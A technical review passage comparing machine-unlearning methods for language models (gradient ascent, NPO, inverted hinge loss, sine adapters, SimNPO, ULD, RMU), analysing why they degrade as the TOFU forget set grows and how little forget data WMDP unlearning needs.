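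The gradients show why the retain loss reacts too late. In a direction where forgotten and retained examples are alike, gradient ascent pushes with strength 1 − p_F and the retain loss pulls back with strength λ(1 − p_R), where p_F and p_R are the probabilities of the true tokens in the forgotten and retained examples. At first the model predicts the retained answers well, so p_R is close to 1 and the pull is almost zero, and it grows only as the model gets worse at predicting them.

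Movement in this direction stops when the two forces are equal. Once p_F is near zero, that happens at p_R = 1 − 1/λ. With λ = 1 the model loses the retained answer too, with λ = 2 it gives that answer a probability of 0.5, and with λ = 5 it gives it 0.8. NPO multiplies the push by W, so the forces balance at p_R = 1 − W/λ. When W has fallen to 0.02, a retain weight of 1 keeps p_R at 0.98. AdamW doesn't move this point because it rescales the push and the pull together.

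This is a worst case, because forgotten and retained examples also differ in some directions, and training can use those directions to restore the retained answers. This is harder when the examples differ less, which is consistent with Cha and colleagues' forget10 result, where gradient difference preserved most of the model's general knowledge but its knowledge of few retained authors.

*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) treats the same contest as a question of stability. Near the trained model, each step multiplies a small deviation in the weights by

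$$J = I - \eta(1-\alpha)H_R + \eta\alpha H_F$$

Here α is the weight on forgetting, and H_R and H_F are matrices that describe how sharply the retain and forget losses curve. In a direction where αH_F outweighs (1 − α)H_R, the factor is above 1 and the deviation grows exponentially. With a factor of 1.1, for example, 6 steps would multiply the deviation by 1.8 and 63 steps by about 400. The formula holds only close to the starting point, so it describes how a collapse begins but not how far it goes. The paper's full criterion for divergence also accounts for the noise from random batches.

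A forgetting loss whose gradient fades avoids much of this but may stop too early. Yin and colleagues compared 14 methods on three model sizes. They measured the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the true token and the most likely alternative, at the position in each answer where the model was least certain. In 41 of 42 cases, the unlearned model still favoured the true token more than the retrained model did. The exception was gradient difference on Llama-3.1-8B, where the margin fell below the retrained model's only because the model lost its general ability. Yin and colleagues argue that when the forgetting gradient fades, the retain loss keeps the margin high, so training for longer won't help.

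### Growth in the feedforward layers

The logistic model has a single layer, whereas a transformer alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and feedforward layers, which process each token separately. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) analyses how gradient ascent affects a stack of feedforward layers.

The proof assumes that gradient ascent drives the prediction loss to infinity. The gap between the true token's logit and some other logit must then become infinite, so the logits grow without limit. The logits are the product of the last layer's weights and the activations that enter it. If those activations stay bounded, the weights must grow without limit. Otherwise, the last layer's gradients grow without limit along some sequence of steps, because the error signal at the logits never fades.

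A further theorem extends the result on gradient growth to earlier layers. It assumes that the activations entering the last layer stay bounded, that the error signal keeps a fixed share in the direction the last layer amplifies most, and that the layers in between never block the signal completely. The last assumption looks too weak as stated. It requires only that some signal gets through at every step, but that amount could shrink towards zero fast enough to cancel the growth, so the theorem needs a fixed minimum amount to get through.

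*Stable Forgetting* tested this by training low-rank adapters on Phi-1.5 for 1,000 iterations on forget10, using gradient difference and AdamW. Gradient norms reached about 10⁵. The norms of the feedforward components grew to up to 280 times their initial values, while the attention layers grew far less. Neither the retain loss nor AdamW prevented the growth. Passing the adapter weights through a sine function, which keeps them within fixed limits, held the gradient norms between 10 and 100.

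The experiment supports the mechanism, but the effect would be smaller in an ordinary run. With batches of 32, 1,000 update steps on forget10 would be 80 epochs, compared with the usual five or ten. The theory also describes a limit that some models can't reach. Many transformers normalize the activations before the output layer. If finetuning leaves that layer and the normalization frozen, the logits can't grow forever, so the loss is bounded, though the bound is probably far beyond the point where the model stops working.

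### Does early stopping remove the problem?

Stopping early can avoid the worst of the collapse. According to *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), gradient ascent often works on smaller datasets, and researchers usually limit it to a few epochs so that the model doesn't collapse. But gradient ascent leaves little time to stop. With all constants set to 1, it moves from a shift of 3 to a shift of 4 in one step, while NPO takes about 35 steps, from about step 19 to step 54.

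With a larger forget set, end-of-epoch evaluations can miss the right time to stop. If similarity between examples is the main factor, that time depends on the number of steps, not epochs. Gradient ascent's peak at the sixth step on forget01 would then correspond, after allowing for the slower warm-up, to about the tenth step on forget10, which is before the first end-of-epoch evaluation.

The collapse can be just as quick. Yin and colleagues applied gradient ascent to a 1-billion-parameter model that had already been made to unlearn forget10 with another method. Within about ten steps, each on a single example, the loss on the retain set rose into the hundreds, far above the roughly 12 that uniform guessing would give.

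Even with frequent checks, no single stopping point suits every example. Cha and colleagues point out that each sequence needs a different number of updates, but gradient ascent keeps raising the loss on all of them. By the time the model has forgotten the hardest answers, training has gone much too far on the easy ones. *Stable Forgetting* calls early stopping a workaround rather than a solution. NPO weights each example separately, so an easy answer can stop affecting the updates while training continues on the others.

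Early stopping also does not remove the effect of what the examples share. In the model with inputs s and u, a retained answer moves 29% as far as a forgotten one when there are 40 forget examples and 80% as far when there are 400, regardless of the number of epochs. If both runs stop at the same level of forgetting, the 400-example run has still done more than twice as much damage to retained answers. Plain NPO has the same ratio as long as its weights are similar across examples. Changing the ratio requires a retain loss or another way to distinguish the examples to retain from those to forget.

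## Negative preference optimization and other bounded losses from 1% to 90%

NPO can pass TOFU's forgetting test on 10% of the authors and leave a usable model, but only with a retain loss. In experiments that tuned the retain loss's weight for each forget-set size, NPO also passed at 50% and 90% with a higher weight.

Later methods also limit the damage. The inverted hinge loss and SimNPO are bounded losses like NPO's, sine adapters bound the weights instead of the loss, and ULD trains a second model and leaves the original unchanged. Several of these methods keep model utility almost constant as the forget set grows from 1% to 10%. Matching the retrained model is harder, because a model that minimizes a bounded loss usually doesn't behave like the retrained one.

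### NPO at TOFU's three sizes

In April 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of NPO on Llama-2-7B-chat: alone, with a retain loss, and with a KL term on the retain set. At forget01, all three came close to the perfect forget quality of 1, with utility similar to that of older methods. At forget05, only these three exceeded a forget quality of 0.05. At forget10, only NPO with a retain loss stayed above 0.05 and kept most of the model's utility.

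Two of the methods that failed at forget05, DPO and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), also have bounded losses. KTO's loss has the same form as NPO's, plus an offset that grows as the model drifts from its original predictions. The offset makes the gradient on every forget example shrink sooner, so KTO may stop unlearning too early.

Zhang and colleagues show most of these scores only as points on charts. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, reran the experiment with the same model, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs (ten), and reported the numerical scores. The table gives forget quality first and utility second. It includes ULD, LoKU (the inverted hinge loss with a special starting point) and sine adapters, which later subsections explain. The last four rows use low-rank adapters of rank 16.

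| Method | Model | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Llama-2-7B-chat | 10⁻³ / 0.62 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ / 0.62 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ / 0.62 | Ji and colleagues |
| Gradient ascent | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.40 / 0.52 | 0.05 / 0.37 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 0.00 | Ji and colleagues |
| Gradient difference | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.27 / 0.53 | 0.11 / 0.33 | 0.009 / 0.17 | Ji and colleagues |
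| DPO with a retain loss | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.25 / 0.58 | 10⁻⁷ / 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 0.00 | Ji and colleagues |
| NPO alone | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.66 / 0.52 | 0.68 / 0.19 | 0.09 / 0.26 | Ji and colleagues |
| NPO with a KL term | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.44 / 0.48 | 0.07 / 0.32 | Ji and colleagues |
| NPO with a retain loss | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.53 | Ji and colleagues |
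| ULD | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.99 / 0.62 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.48 / 0.62 | Ji and colleagues |
| NPO with a retain loss | Llama-2-7B | 8 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.64 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 0.53 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ / 0.44 | Cha and colleagues |
| Inverted hinge loss | Llama-2-7B | 10⁻⁴ / 0.63 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ / 0.63 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.65 | Cha and colleagues |
| LoKU | Llama-2-7B | 7 × 10⁻⁴ / 0.62 | 0.013 / 0.63 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 0.64 | Cha and colleagues |
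| Sine adapters | Llama-2-7B | 0.92 / 0.68 | 0.51 / 0.64 | 0.87 / 0.68 | *Stable Forgetting* |

Ji and colleagues write that NPO loses 17% of utility on average across the three forget-set sizes. That figure fits NPO with a retain loss, which lost 8%, 29% and 15%. NPO alone lost an average of 48%.

The rerun agrees with the original on the main point, that NPO needs a retain loss at forget10. But its NPO scores at forget01 are between 0.52 and 0.66 instead of close to 1, which Ji and colleagues attribute to random seeds. This difference is small because forget01 has only 40 questions. A score of 0.58 corresponds to a gap of 7 questions between the two truth-ratio distributions, and a score of 0.99 to a gap of 4. Gradient difference also passes at forget05 in the rerun, while no older method did in the original. Both papers report each method at its best epoch, but Zhang and colleagues average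 five seeds, which tends to flatten a brief peak.

Forget quality falls in the table mostly because the test becomes more sensitive as the forget set grows. For NPO with a retain loss, the scores of 0.58, 0.46 and 0.29 correspond to gaps of about 0.18, 0.09 and 0.08, if forget10 uses 300 questions as in TOFU. For ULD, the gaps are about 0.10, 0.07 and 0.07. Smaller samples have larger gaps by chance, so the shrinking gaps don't show that forgetting improved with size, but there is no sign that it got worse.

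Utility also did not fall steadily as the forget set grew. NPO with a retain loss scored 0.44 at forget05 and 0.53 at forget10. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in two newer models. The larger task trains on more retained pairs, which may explain the increase.

DPO shows that a bounded loss can still destroy a model's utility. It had the best utility of the older methods at forget01, but its utility had fallen to 0.02 at forget05. Its ROUGE score on retained authors was about 0.01, so the model had probably learned to refuse nearly every question.

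NPO's advantage also depends on how the model is trained. Cha and colleagues ran it with a retain loss and low-rank adapters for five epochs, and it failed the forgetting test at every forget-set size. At forget10 its utility was 0.44, the same as gradient difference in that set-up.

### Why forget quality rises and falls with the retain weight

On forget10, Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of NPO's retain loss from 0 to 5. Utility rose throughout this range, as expected. To their surprise, forget quality also rose until the weight reached 2. It fell at higher weights.

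One conjecture is that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific fact. A retrained model behaves this way too. Sample outputs fit this account, since the unlearned model answered questions about forgotten authors in fluent sentences and the usual style, but got the facts wrong.

This combination scores well on the truth ratio because the true and false answers have almost the same wording. If a model keeps that wording, the ratio depends mainly on whether the model knows the fact. A model that has lost the wording gives all the answers low and erratic probabilities, so its ratios can land on either side of the retrained model's.

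The later fall probably has a simpler cause. Under AdamW, a higher retain weight reduces the forgetting term's share of each step without making the step larger, so the same number of steps would do less unlearning. If the two gradients were equally large, that share would be a third at weight 2 and a sixth at weight 5. Zhang and colleagues offer this explanation only as a possibility. Training the weight-5 model for longer would test it, since extra steps should restore the forget quality if the explanation is right.

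A larger forget set raises the best weight for two reasons. One is that the biographies have content in common. In the simple model where 1% of each input is shared, a retained answer moves 80% as far as a forgotten one with 400 forget examples, and 95% as far with 2,000. Without a retain loss, the two groups therefore move almost equally far when the forget set is large.

The second reason is the length of the run. The push and the pull on similar examples balance at a retained probability of 1 − W/λ, where W is NPO's weight on a forget example and λ is the retain weight. If W has only fallen to 0.48, they balance at 0.52 with λ = 1, 0.90 with λ = 5 and 0.96 with λ = 12. The retain weight matters more in a long run because the retained answers have time to fall that far, while a short run may end long before they do.

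### Forgetting 20% to 90% of the authors

Zhang and colleagues built larger tasks from the same 200 authors. With equal weights on the forget and retain losses, NPO with a retain loss was the only method to pass at 20% and 30%. At 50% its forget quality was about 0.001, too low to pass but far above that of the other methods. When they raised the retain weight to 5 at 50% and to 12 at 90%, both runs passed with utility above 0.55.

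The next table adds a rough estimate of how much training went into forgetting in those results. It assumes batches of 32, ten epochs and one retained pair for each forget pair, as in TOFU. The "forgetting steps" are the update steps divided by one plus the retain weight. The estimate is rough because it treats the forget and retain gradients as equally large.

| Share forgotten | Pairs to retain | Update steps | Uses of each retained pair | Retain weight | Forgetting steps | Forget quality |
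|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,600 | 125 | 1.1 | 1 | 63 | above 0.05 |
| 20% | 3,200 | 250 | 2.5 | 1 | 125 | above 0.05 |
| 30% | 2,800 | 375 | 4.3 | 1 | 188 | above 0.05 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 625 | 10 | 1 | 313 | about 0.001 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 625 | 10 | 5 | 104 | above 0.05 |
| 90% | 400 | 1,125 | 90 | 12 | 87 | above 0.05 |

The one failure is the run with the most forgetting steps. Raising the retain weight brought the number of forgetting steps back to about its level at 10% or 20%, so the tuned weights may work partly by cancelling the extra training that comes with a larger forget set. But that can't be the whole explanation if 0.001 was the failed run's best score, because a ten-epoch run at 50% reaches 125 and 375 steps before it ends at 625. Running the 50% task with equal weights for only two or three epochs, with its own learning-rate schedule, would help separate the two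 effects.

The forget quality scores at these sizes still cover only the 20 authors in forget10, who are a fifth of the forgotten authors at 50% and a ninth at 90%. Zhang and colleagues chose not to write the missing test answers for the other authors because a difference in style could have shifted the scores. Training treats the 20 authors the same as the others, so they are probably fairly typical.

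Utility at 90% needs more caution because the 400 pairs left to retain are the same 400 that TOFU reserves for evaluation. During unlearning, the model would have trained on each of them about 90 times, compared with about once at 10%, which makes high scores on retained authors much easier to get. The questions about real authors and world facts don't have this problem, and because utility is a harmonic mean, a score of 0.55 means the model still did reasonably well on them.

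NPO also benefits from tuning, since Zhang and colleagues chose its weights separately for 50% and 90% but describe no such search for the other methods. A fair comparison would include gradient difference with a retain weight of 12. By the same balance argument, that weight would keep a retained answer at a probability of about 0.92 even in the worst case, though the method might still fail the forgetting test.

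At these sizes, TOFU no longer resembles a realistic unlearning request. Once the forget set exceeds a third of the authors, ten epochs of unlearning take more steps than five epochs of retraining on the remaining authors. At 90%, unlearning takes 1,125 steps and retraining takes 63. A company whose model had learned the data in pretraining couldn't retrain it so quickly, so the experiment is useful as a stress test of the loss but much less useful for estimating compute requirements.

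### The inverted hinge loss

Cha and colleagues replace gradient ascent's loss with one that compares the true token's probability, p, with that of the most likely wrong token, p*:

$$L_{IHL} = 1 + p - p^{*}$$

The loss always lies between 0 and 2. Its push on the true token's logit is p(1 − p + p*), which shrinks as the token becomes unlikely. The push is also small at the beginning, when the model is almost certain of the true token. The table compares this loss with gradient ascent, using invented probabilities.

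| True token | Best wrong token | Push from gradient ascent | Push from inverted hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.016 |

Gradient ascent gets stronger as unlearning proceeds, while the inverted hinge loss is strongest midway and then weakens to almost nothing. This loss is safe but slow, at least with low-rank adapters, because their usual random starting weights made it hard to lower.

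LoKU speeds up unlearning by choosing a better starting point for the adapter. It estimates each weight's importance from the squared gradients of the prediction loss, and divides the importance for the forget set by that for the retain set. It then puts the part of the weights that matters most for forgetting into the adapter and subtracts it from the frozen weights. The model's behaviour doesn't change at first, but training now acts directly on that part.

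Comparing methods from this same starting point also isolates the effect of a bounded loss. At forget01 and rank 16, gradient difference had a utility of 0.00 after about six steps, while LoKU kept 0.62. Gradient difference still passed the forgetting test, with a score of 0.33, and LoKU failed it.

LoKU's utility on Llama-2-7B stayed between 0.61 and 0.65 at all three forget-set sizes and all four adapter ranks, but it passed the forgetting test in only 1 of those 12 cases, forget10 at rank 4, with a score of 0.29. The average truth ratios show why. On forget10, the ratio is 0.51 for the untouched model and 0.67 for the retrained model. At rank 16, LoKU's ratio was 0.56 on forget01 after about 6 steps, which is too little forgetting, 0.69 on forget05 after 31 steps, which is roughly the right amount, and 0.79 on forget10 after 63 steps, which is too much.

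Overshooting can make the forgotten data stand out again, which Cha and colleagues compare to the Streisand effect, where an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. The loss does not prevent this, because it keeps falling until the true token's probability is zero. The result means that flat utility from 1% to 10% is weak evidence that a method handles forget-set size well.

### Limiting the weights instead of the loss

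*Stable Forgetting* keeps the unbounded loss of gradient difference but bounds the weight changes made by adapters in the feedforward layers. Its sine adapter adds sin(ωABᵀ) to a layer's weights instead of ABᵀ, the product of the adapter's two matrices, so each entry of the added matrix stays between −1 and 1 however far training moves A and B. In a comparison on forget10, ω was set to 100.

On Phi-1.5 at rank 4, the reported forget quality is 0.94, 0.22 and 0.94 at the three sizes. The reported utility is 0.52 each time, the same as before unlearning. If these numbers are right, sine adapters nearly remove the effect of size, apart from an unexplained dip at forget05.

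There are good reasons to doubt these scores. On forget10, the average truth ratio is 0.48 both before and after unlearning, while the retrained model's is 0.63. A score of 0.94 requires two almost identical distributions, which is hard to reconcile with averages so different. The paper also reports an average of 0.72 over five runs in what looks like the same configuration. For a model with 70 billion parameters, its table lists scores between 0.42 and 0.48, but its text gives 0.85 to 0.92.

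The baselines are unreliable too. *Stable Forgetting* lists LoKU at 0.29 on forget10 with Llama-2-7B at rank 16, but Cha and colleagues measured 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ at that rank and 0.29 at rank 4.

Its comparison of different functions on forget10 is more informative about the mechanism. Replacing the sine with ReLU, which has no upper limit, left a utility of 0.02. Clipping the weights to between −1.5 and 1.5 left 0.35, and the smooth bounded functions left 0.47 to 0.52. Limits help, but clipping also imposes limits, so smoothness or some other property of the functions must matter too. A limit of 1 is also very loose for a single weight in a large feedforward layer, where typical values are a few hundredths.

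### SimNPO

*Simplicity Prevails*, the paper that found most of NPO's weights still near 1 in the first epoch, proposes SimNPO as a remedy. SimNPO drops NPO's comparison with the original model and uses the answer's typical probability per token, q. Without an optional margin term, the weight on each example's gradient is

$$W_{SimNPO} = \frac{2}{|y|}\cdot\frac{q^{\beta}}{1+q^{\beta}}$$

where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. Suppose the model starts with q = 0.9 for one answer and q = 0.3 for another of the same length. NPO gives both a weight of 1, because neither has moved yet. With β = 2, SimNPO gives them 0.90 and 0.17 (before the division by length), so it spends less effort on the answer that the model hardly knew. Dividing by length also keeps long answers from dominating a batch.

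This could matter more for large forget sets, which are likely to contain a wider range of easy and hard answers. Dorna and colleagues rank SimNPO first of eight methods on ten metrics, but warn that their ranking procedure has limits. They don't compare forget-set sizes, so the ranking isn't evidence that SimNPO degrades more slowly than NPO as the forget set grows.

### Subtracting a model that remembers

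In unlearning from logit difference (ULD), Ji and colleagues reverse the training objective. They train a small assistant model to remember the forget set and to give every token the same probability on the retain set. When the original model answers a question, ULD subtracts a multiple of the assistant's logits from the original's.

Suppose the original model gives "historical" a logit of 6 and "romance" a logit of 4, so it favours the true genre by about 7 to 1. The assistant model has memorized the fact and gives them logits of 5 and 1. Subtracting the assistant's logits from the original model's leaves 1 for "historical" and 3 for "romance", so the odds become about 7 to 1 in favour of romance. On a question about a retained author, the assistant's logits are all equal, so subtracting them leaves the original model's probabilities unchanged.

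Both parts of the assistant's loss are bounded below. The forget part is ordinary training on the forget set, and the retain part reaches its minimum when the assistant's output probabilities are uniform. The assistant consists of the first 8 of Llama-2's 32 layers, the output layer and a low-rank adapter with under 20 million trainable parameters. Each training epoch takes less than a third as long as with NPO.

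In the comparison by Ji and colleagues, ULD had the best forget quality and utility at all three forget-set sizes. Its utility stayed at 0.62, but size had a small effect on its ROUGE score for retained authors, which fell from 0.98 at forget01 to 0.93 at forget05 and 0.86 at forget10.

The result also depends heavily on extra training data. The assistant learns from paraphrases of the forget set, and its retain set includes wrong answers about the forgotten authors. Without either, forget quality at forget10 dropped to 10⁻⁷ and utility to 0.53. TOFU computes the truth ratio from the same two kinds of text, so part of ULD's advantage may come from training on material that resembles the test. But the extra data alone doesn't explain the advantage, since giving it to NPO with a KL term lowered that method's forget quality from 0.07 to 0.0001.

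ULD doesn't change the original model's weights, so anyone who has them can leave out the assistant model and get the forgotten answers back. ULD therefore suits a company that serves its model over the internet much better than one that publishes the weights. A regulator that applies erasure rights to the weights themselves may not accept it.

### Standings in 2026

No method has a clear lead at forget10. The forget quality scores that seem reliable include 0.58 for *Nullify* and 0.48 for ULD, measured on different models and with different evaluation code. Both scores correspond to gaps of roughly 0.06 or 0.07, about as large as the gap between two of TOFU's retrained models, so forget quality can hardly rank methods at that level.

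Stricter tests, such as Yin and colleagues' margin comparisons, still show differences from the retrained model. A method can therefore score at the top of TOFU's own scale and still remove too little.

Method rankings change with forget-set size. In the rerun by Ji and colleagues, NPO without a retain loss had higher forget quality than NPO with one at forget01 (0.66 versus 0.58) but much lower at forget10 (0.09 versus 0.29). DPO's utility fell from the best among the older methods to zero. In the forgetting scores from *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, KL minimization and refusal training also swapped places between 1% and 10%. ULD was an exception and stayed first throughout. A developer who chooses a method by its forget01 results may therefore choose one of the worst for a larger request.

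Recent papers report different forget-set sizes. *Cascade*, *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* and *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* cover all three, while *Temper-Then-Tilt* compares methods at 5% and 10%. Wang and colleagues and the GUARD-IT evaluation stop at 5%, so they leave out the size at which DPO and gradient ascent lost all their utility.

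## Representation methods and how many forget examples they need

Representation misdirection (RMU) moves a model's internal activations towards a fixed target, so its loss has a minimum that training can reach. This stops the model from drifting indefinitely, but the method is still sensitive to forget-set size. In one of the few papers to test RMU on all three TOFU tasks, it passes the forgetting test on the 1% forget set and fails on the 5% and 10% sets.

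On WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, unlearning with 30 documents lowers a model's test accuracy about as much as unlearning with 600. This is compatible with the TOFU finding because a larger TOFU task contains more knowledge to remove, while the WMDP experiment changed only the number of examples used to remove the same knowledge.

### RMU step by step

RMU interferes with each token's activation partway through the model:

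1. The experimenter picks a layer, usually layer 7, and trains only that layer and the two before it.
2. The program draws a random vector, with each component between 0 and 1, and rescales it to length 1. Multiplying this vector, u, by a scale c gives the target, which stays fixed during training.
3. On forget data, the program measures the squared distance between each token's activation and the target.
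4. On retain data, it measures the squared distance between each token's activation and the one that a frozen copy of the original model produces.
5. The update step lowers the first distance plus λ times the second.

With h(t) for the current activation of token t and h_ref(t) for the original one, the loss is

$$L_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h(t)-cu\rVert^2\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h(t)-h_{ref}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

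RMU comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The method in the paper's first version prompted the model once as a novice in some topic and once as an expert, then moved the activations on forget data along the difference between the two resulting activations. RMU moves them along a random direction instead.

Training is fast because the loss doesn't depend on the later layers. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) reports about 2 seconds per epoch for RMU and 8 for NPO on forget10.

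### What happens at the target

Neither term of RMU's loss can fall below zero. Unlike NPO's loss, RMU's forget term reaches zero at a finite point, where the activations match their target. The gradient with respect to an activation is proportional to its distance from the target, and if one step overshoots, the next pulls the activation back.

The loss also limits the damage when forgotten and retained texts produce the same activation. The two terms then pull it in different directions, and their sum is lowest at

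$$h = \frac{cu + \lambda h_{ref}}{1+\lambda}$$

The activation therefore moves 1/(1 + λ) of the way to the target, no matter how long training lasts. That is half the distance when λ = 1 and about 1% of it when λ = 100.

A bounded loss can still do a lot of harm if its minimum is in a bad place. Shkabrii and colleagues split the forget term for m tokens into two parts, where h̄ is the average activation:

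$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\lVert h_j-cu\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar h-cu\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert^2$$

Suppose activations had only two components, two tokens had the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the target was (5, 5). Each token's squared distance to the target is 20. Of this, 18 is the squared distance from the tokens' average, (2, 2), to the target, and 2 is the spread of the tokens around that average. Moving the average to the target removes only the 18. The loss reaches zero only when both tokens have the same activation, (5, 5).

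At that point, the later layers can no longer distinguish the forgotten tokens. One of TOFU's fictional authors has a father who is a florist and a mother who is a game developer. Shkabrii and colleagues point out that if every activation reaches the target, the model must give both parents the same occupation or give no answer. A retrained model gives each parent a different made-up occupation. Training RMU all the way to its minimum therefore overshoots the behaviour that TOFU rewards.

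The collapse can also spread to related facts. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a model on 1,024 invented people, each with an occupation and a university major, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them and keep the majors. RMU brought accuracy on the occupations close to random guessing, but accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19%. Tuning the layer and other settings did not solve the problem. Their own method, PINT, which only makes the activations uninformative about the next token, kept accuracy on the majors at 97%. TOFU has no task that requires removing one fact about a person while keeping another.

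The scale c sets how far the activations must move, and no single value suits every model. When *REVS* (2024) adapted RMU to remove single sensitive tokens, it used a scale of 1,000 for email addresses in Llama-3-8B and 0.16 for those in GPT-J. Adaptive RMU, a variant described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), sets the scale from the length of each forget example's original activation. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the scale, the target layer and the trained layers independently. A size comparison with one fixed scale may therefore partly measure how well that scale suits the model.

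### RMU on TOFU

Few papers report RMU at all three TOFU sizes. *OFMU* (2025), which proposes a two-stage unlearning method, does so for two models, with results averaged over five runs. The table adds the gap between the unlearned and retrained models' truth-ratio distributions, calculated backwards from the paper's test scores. The calculation assumes 400 forget10 questions because the paper's lowest forget10 scores are the lowest possible with that number. The last column gives the paper's truth-ratio score on forget-set questions for the model before unlearning, the model after RMU and the retrained model.

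| Model | Task | Forget quality | Gap before | Gap after | Utility | Truth ratio: before / RMU / retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | forget01 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.56 / 0.65 / 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | forget05 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.81 / 0.67 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | forget10 | 7 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.54 / 0.82 / 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | forget01 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.48 / 0.71 / 0.66 |
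| Llama-3.2-1B | forget05 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.48 / 0.78 / 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | forget10 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.49 / 0.77 / 0.64 |

Most of the drop in forget quality as the forget set grows from 5% to 10% comes from the larger number of questions, since the gap barely grows on one model and shrinks on the other. The change from 1% to 5% is real, because the gap widens on both models.

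*OFMU* attributes RMU's low scores to incomplete forgetting, but the truth ratios suggest the opposite. At 5% and 10% they are well above the retrained model's, so the unlearned model finds true and false answers almost equally likely, as one would expect if its activations had collapsed. The ratios also level off between 5% and 10%, as they should if the activations have already reached their target. The 1% run, which is much shorter if the number of epochs is fixed, may have passed because it ended before the activations reached that target.

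The loss of utility on Llama-2 is harder to explain. *OFMU* says that RMU preserves utility well, but its tables show this only for the smaller model. A low value in just one of the score's nine parts could reduce utility to 0.02. An unsuitable scale could also be the cause.

Results at a single forget-set size vary widely between models. *Cascade* reports that after RMU on forget01, the probability of the answers to be forgotten was 0.45 on Llama-3.2-1B, 0.89 on Llama-3.2-3B, 0.97 on Qwen3-4B and 0.99 on Qwen3-1.7B, so RMU had removed almost nothing from the Qwen models. Shkabrii and colleagues tune RMU separately for each TOFU size, including the layer it targets, and compare whole curves of utility against forgetting, which is safer than comparing single models.

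On forget10, Dorna and colleagues rank RMU second of eight tuned methods, although its utility score of 0.61 is the lowest. Their utility score combines TOFU's model utility with the fluency of answers to forget-set questions, so RMU may have lost points mainly for answering questions about the forgotten authors with gibberish. That would fit *OFMU*'s result for the same model, where the ordinary utility score hardly fell.

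### How much must go, and how much data to supply

In TOFU, the amount of knowledge to remove and the number of examples for removing it grow together. An experimenter could separate the two by trying to remove knowledge of 20 authors using only 2 of the 20 question-answer pairs about each.

In WMDP, the target is a field of knowledge, and the forget set is a sample of text from that field, with biomedical papers for biology and passages from GitHub for computer security. The test has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology and 1,987 on computer security. *The WMDP Benchmark* withholds these questions from the unlearning method because the goal is to remove a whole field using limited samples. Adding documents to the forget set therefore doesn't change what the model has to forget.

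The knowledge comes from the model's general training, so no retrained model exists for comparison. Success means an accuracy of 25%, the level of random guessing. Researchers usually use MMLU, a general-knowledge test in 57 subjects, to measure what the model keeps.

### Thirty documents instead of 600

Pal and colleagues used WMDP to test how little forget data is enough, unlearning Zephyr-7B with the full forget set and with random subsets of it. They called the result a coreset effect, since a coreset is a small subset that can stand in for a whole dataset. They measured unlearning effectiveness as 100 minus test accuracy, so 75 corresponds to guessing. The table gives effectiveness first and MMLU accuracy second. The 10% and 5% rows are averages over five random draws.

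| Forget data | RMU, biology | NPO, biology | RMU, security | NPO, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 / 58.5 | 35.4 / 58.5 | 55.5 / 58.5 | 55.5 / 58.5 |
| Full set | 69.5 / 57.5 | 74.1 / 52.2 | 73.6 / 57.9 | 68.2 / 56.8 |
| 10% | 72.4 / 56.7 | 74.5 / 50.7 | 74.0 / 58.0 | 68.2 / 56.9 |
| 5% | 72.0 / 56.7 | 72.5 / 54.1 | 73.3 / 57.9 | 67.2 / 57.2 |

A random 5% of the forget set did about as well as the full set with both RMU and NPO. In biology, RMU did 2.5 points better with the smaller set, but that is not much larger than the standard deviation between random draws (1.8 points), so it isn't good evidence that less data is better. RMU worked with only 1% of the data, while NPO needed about 5%. The three more elaborate ways of choosing documents, such as taking those with the largest gradients, rarely beat random choice by more than chance.

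Smaller forget sets did not reduce the amount of training. RMU ran for 1 epoch on the full set, 10 epochs on 10%, 20 on 5% and 100 on 1%, so the model processed the same number of documents each time. With 1% of the data, RMU took more than 70 epochs to match the full set. That is equivalent to at least 0.7 of an epoch on the full set, so the number of updates was similar. NPO took 140 steps at every size.

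This is effectively a fixed-step experiment, and it is cleaner than the standard TOFU comparison because the target and the amount of training both stay the same. It shows that training repeatedly on a few documents can work as well as training once on many different ones. This may help developers who have trouble collecting forget data, but it doesn't save computing time.

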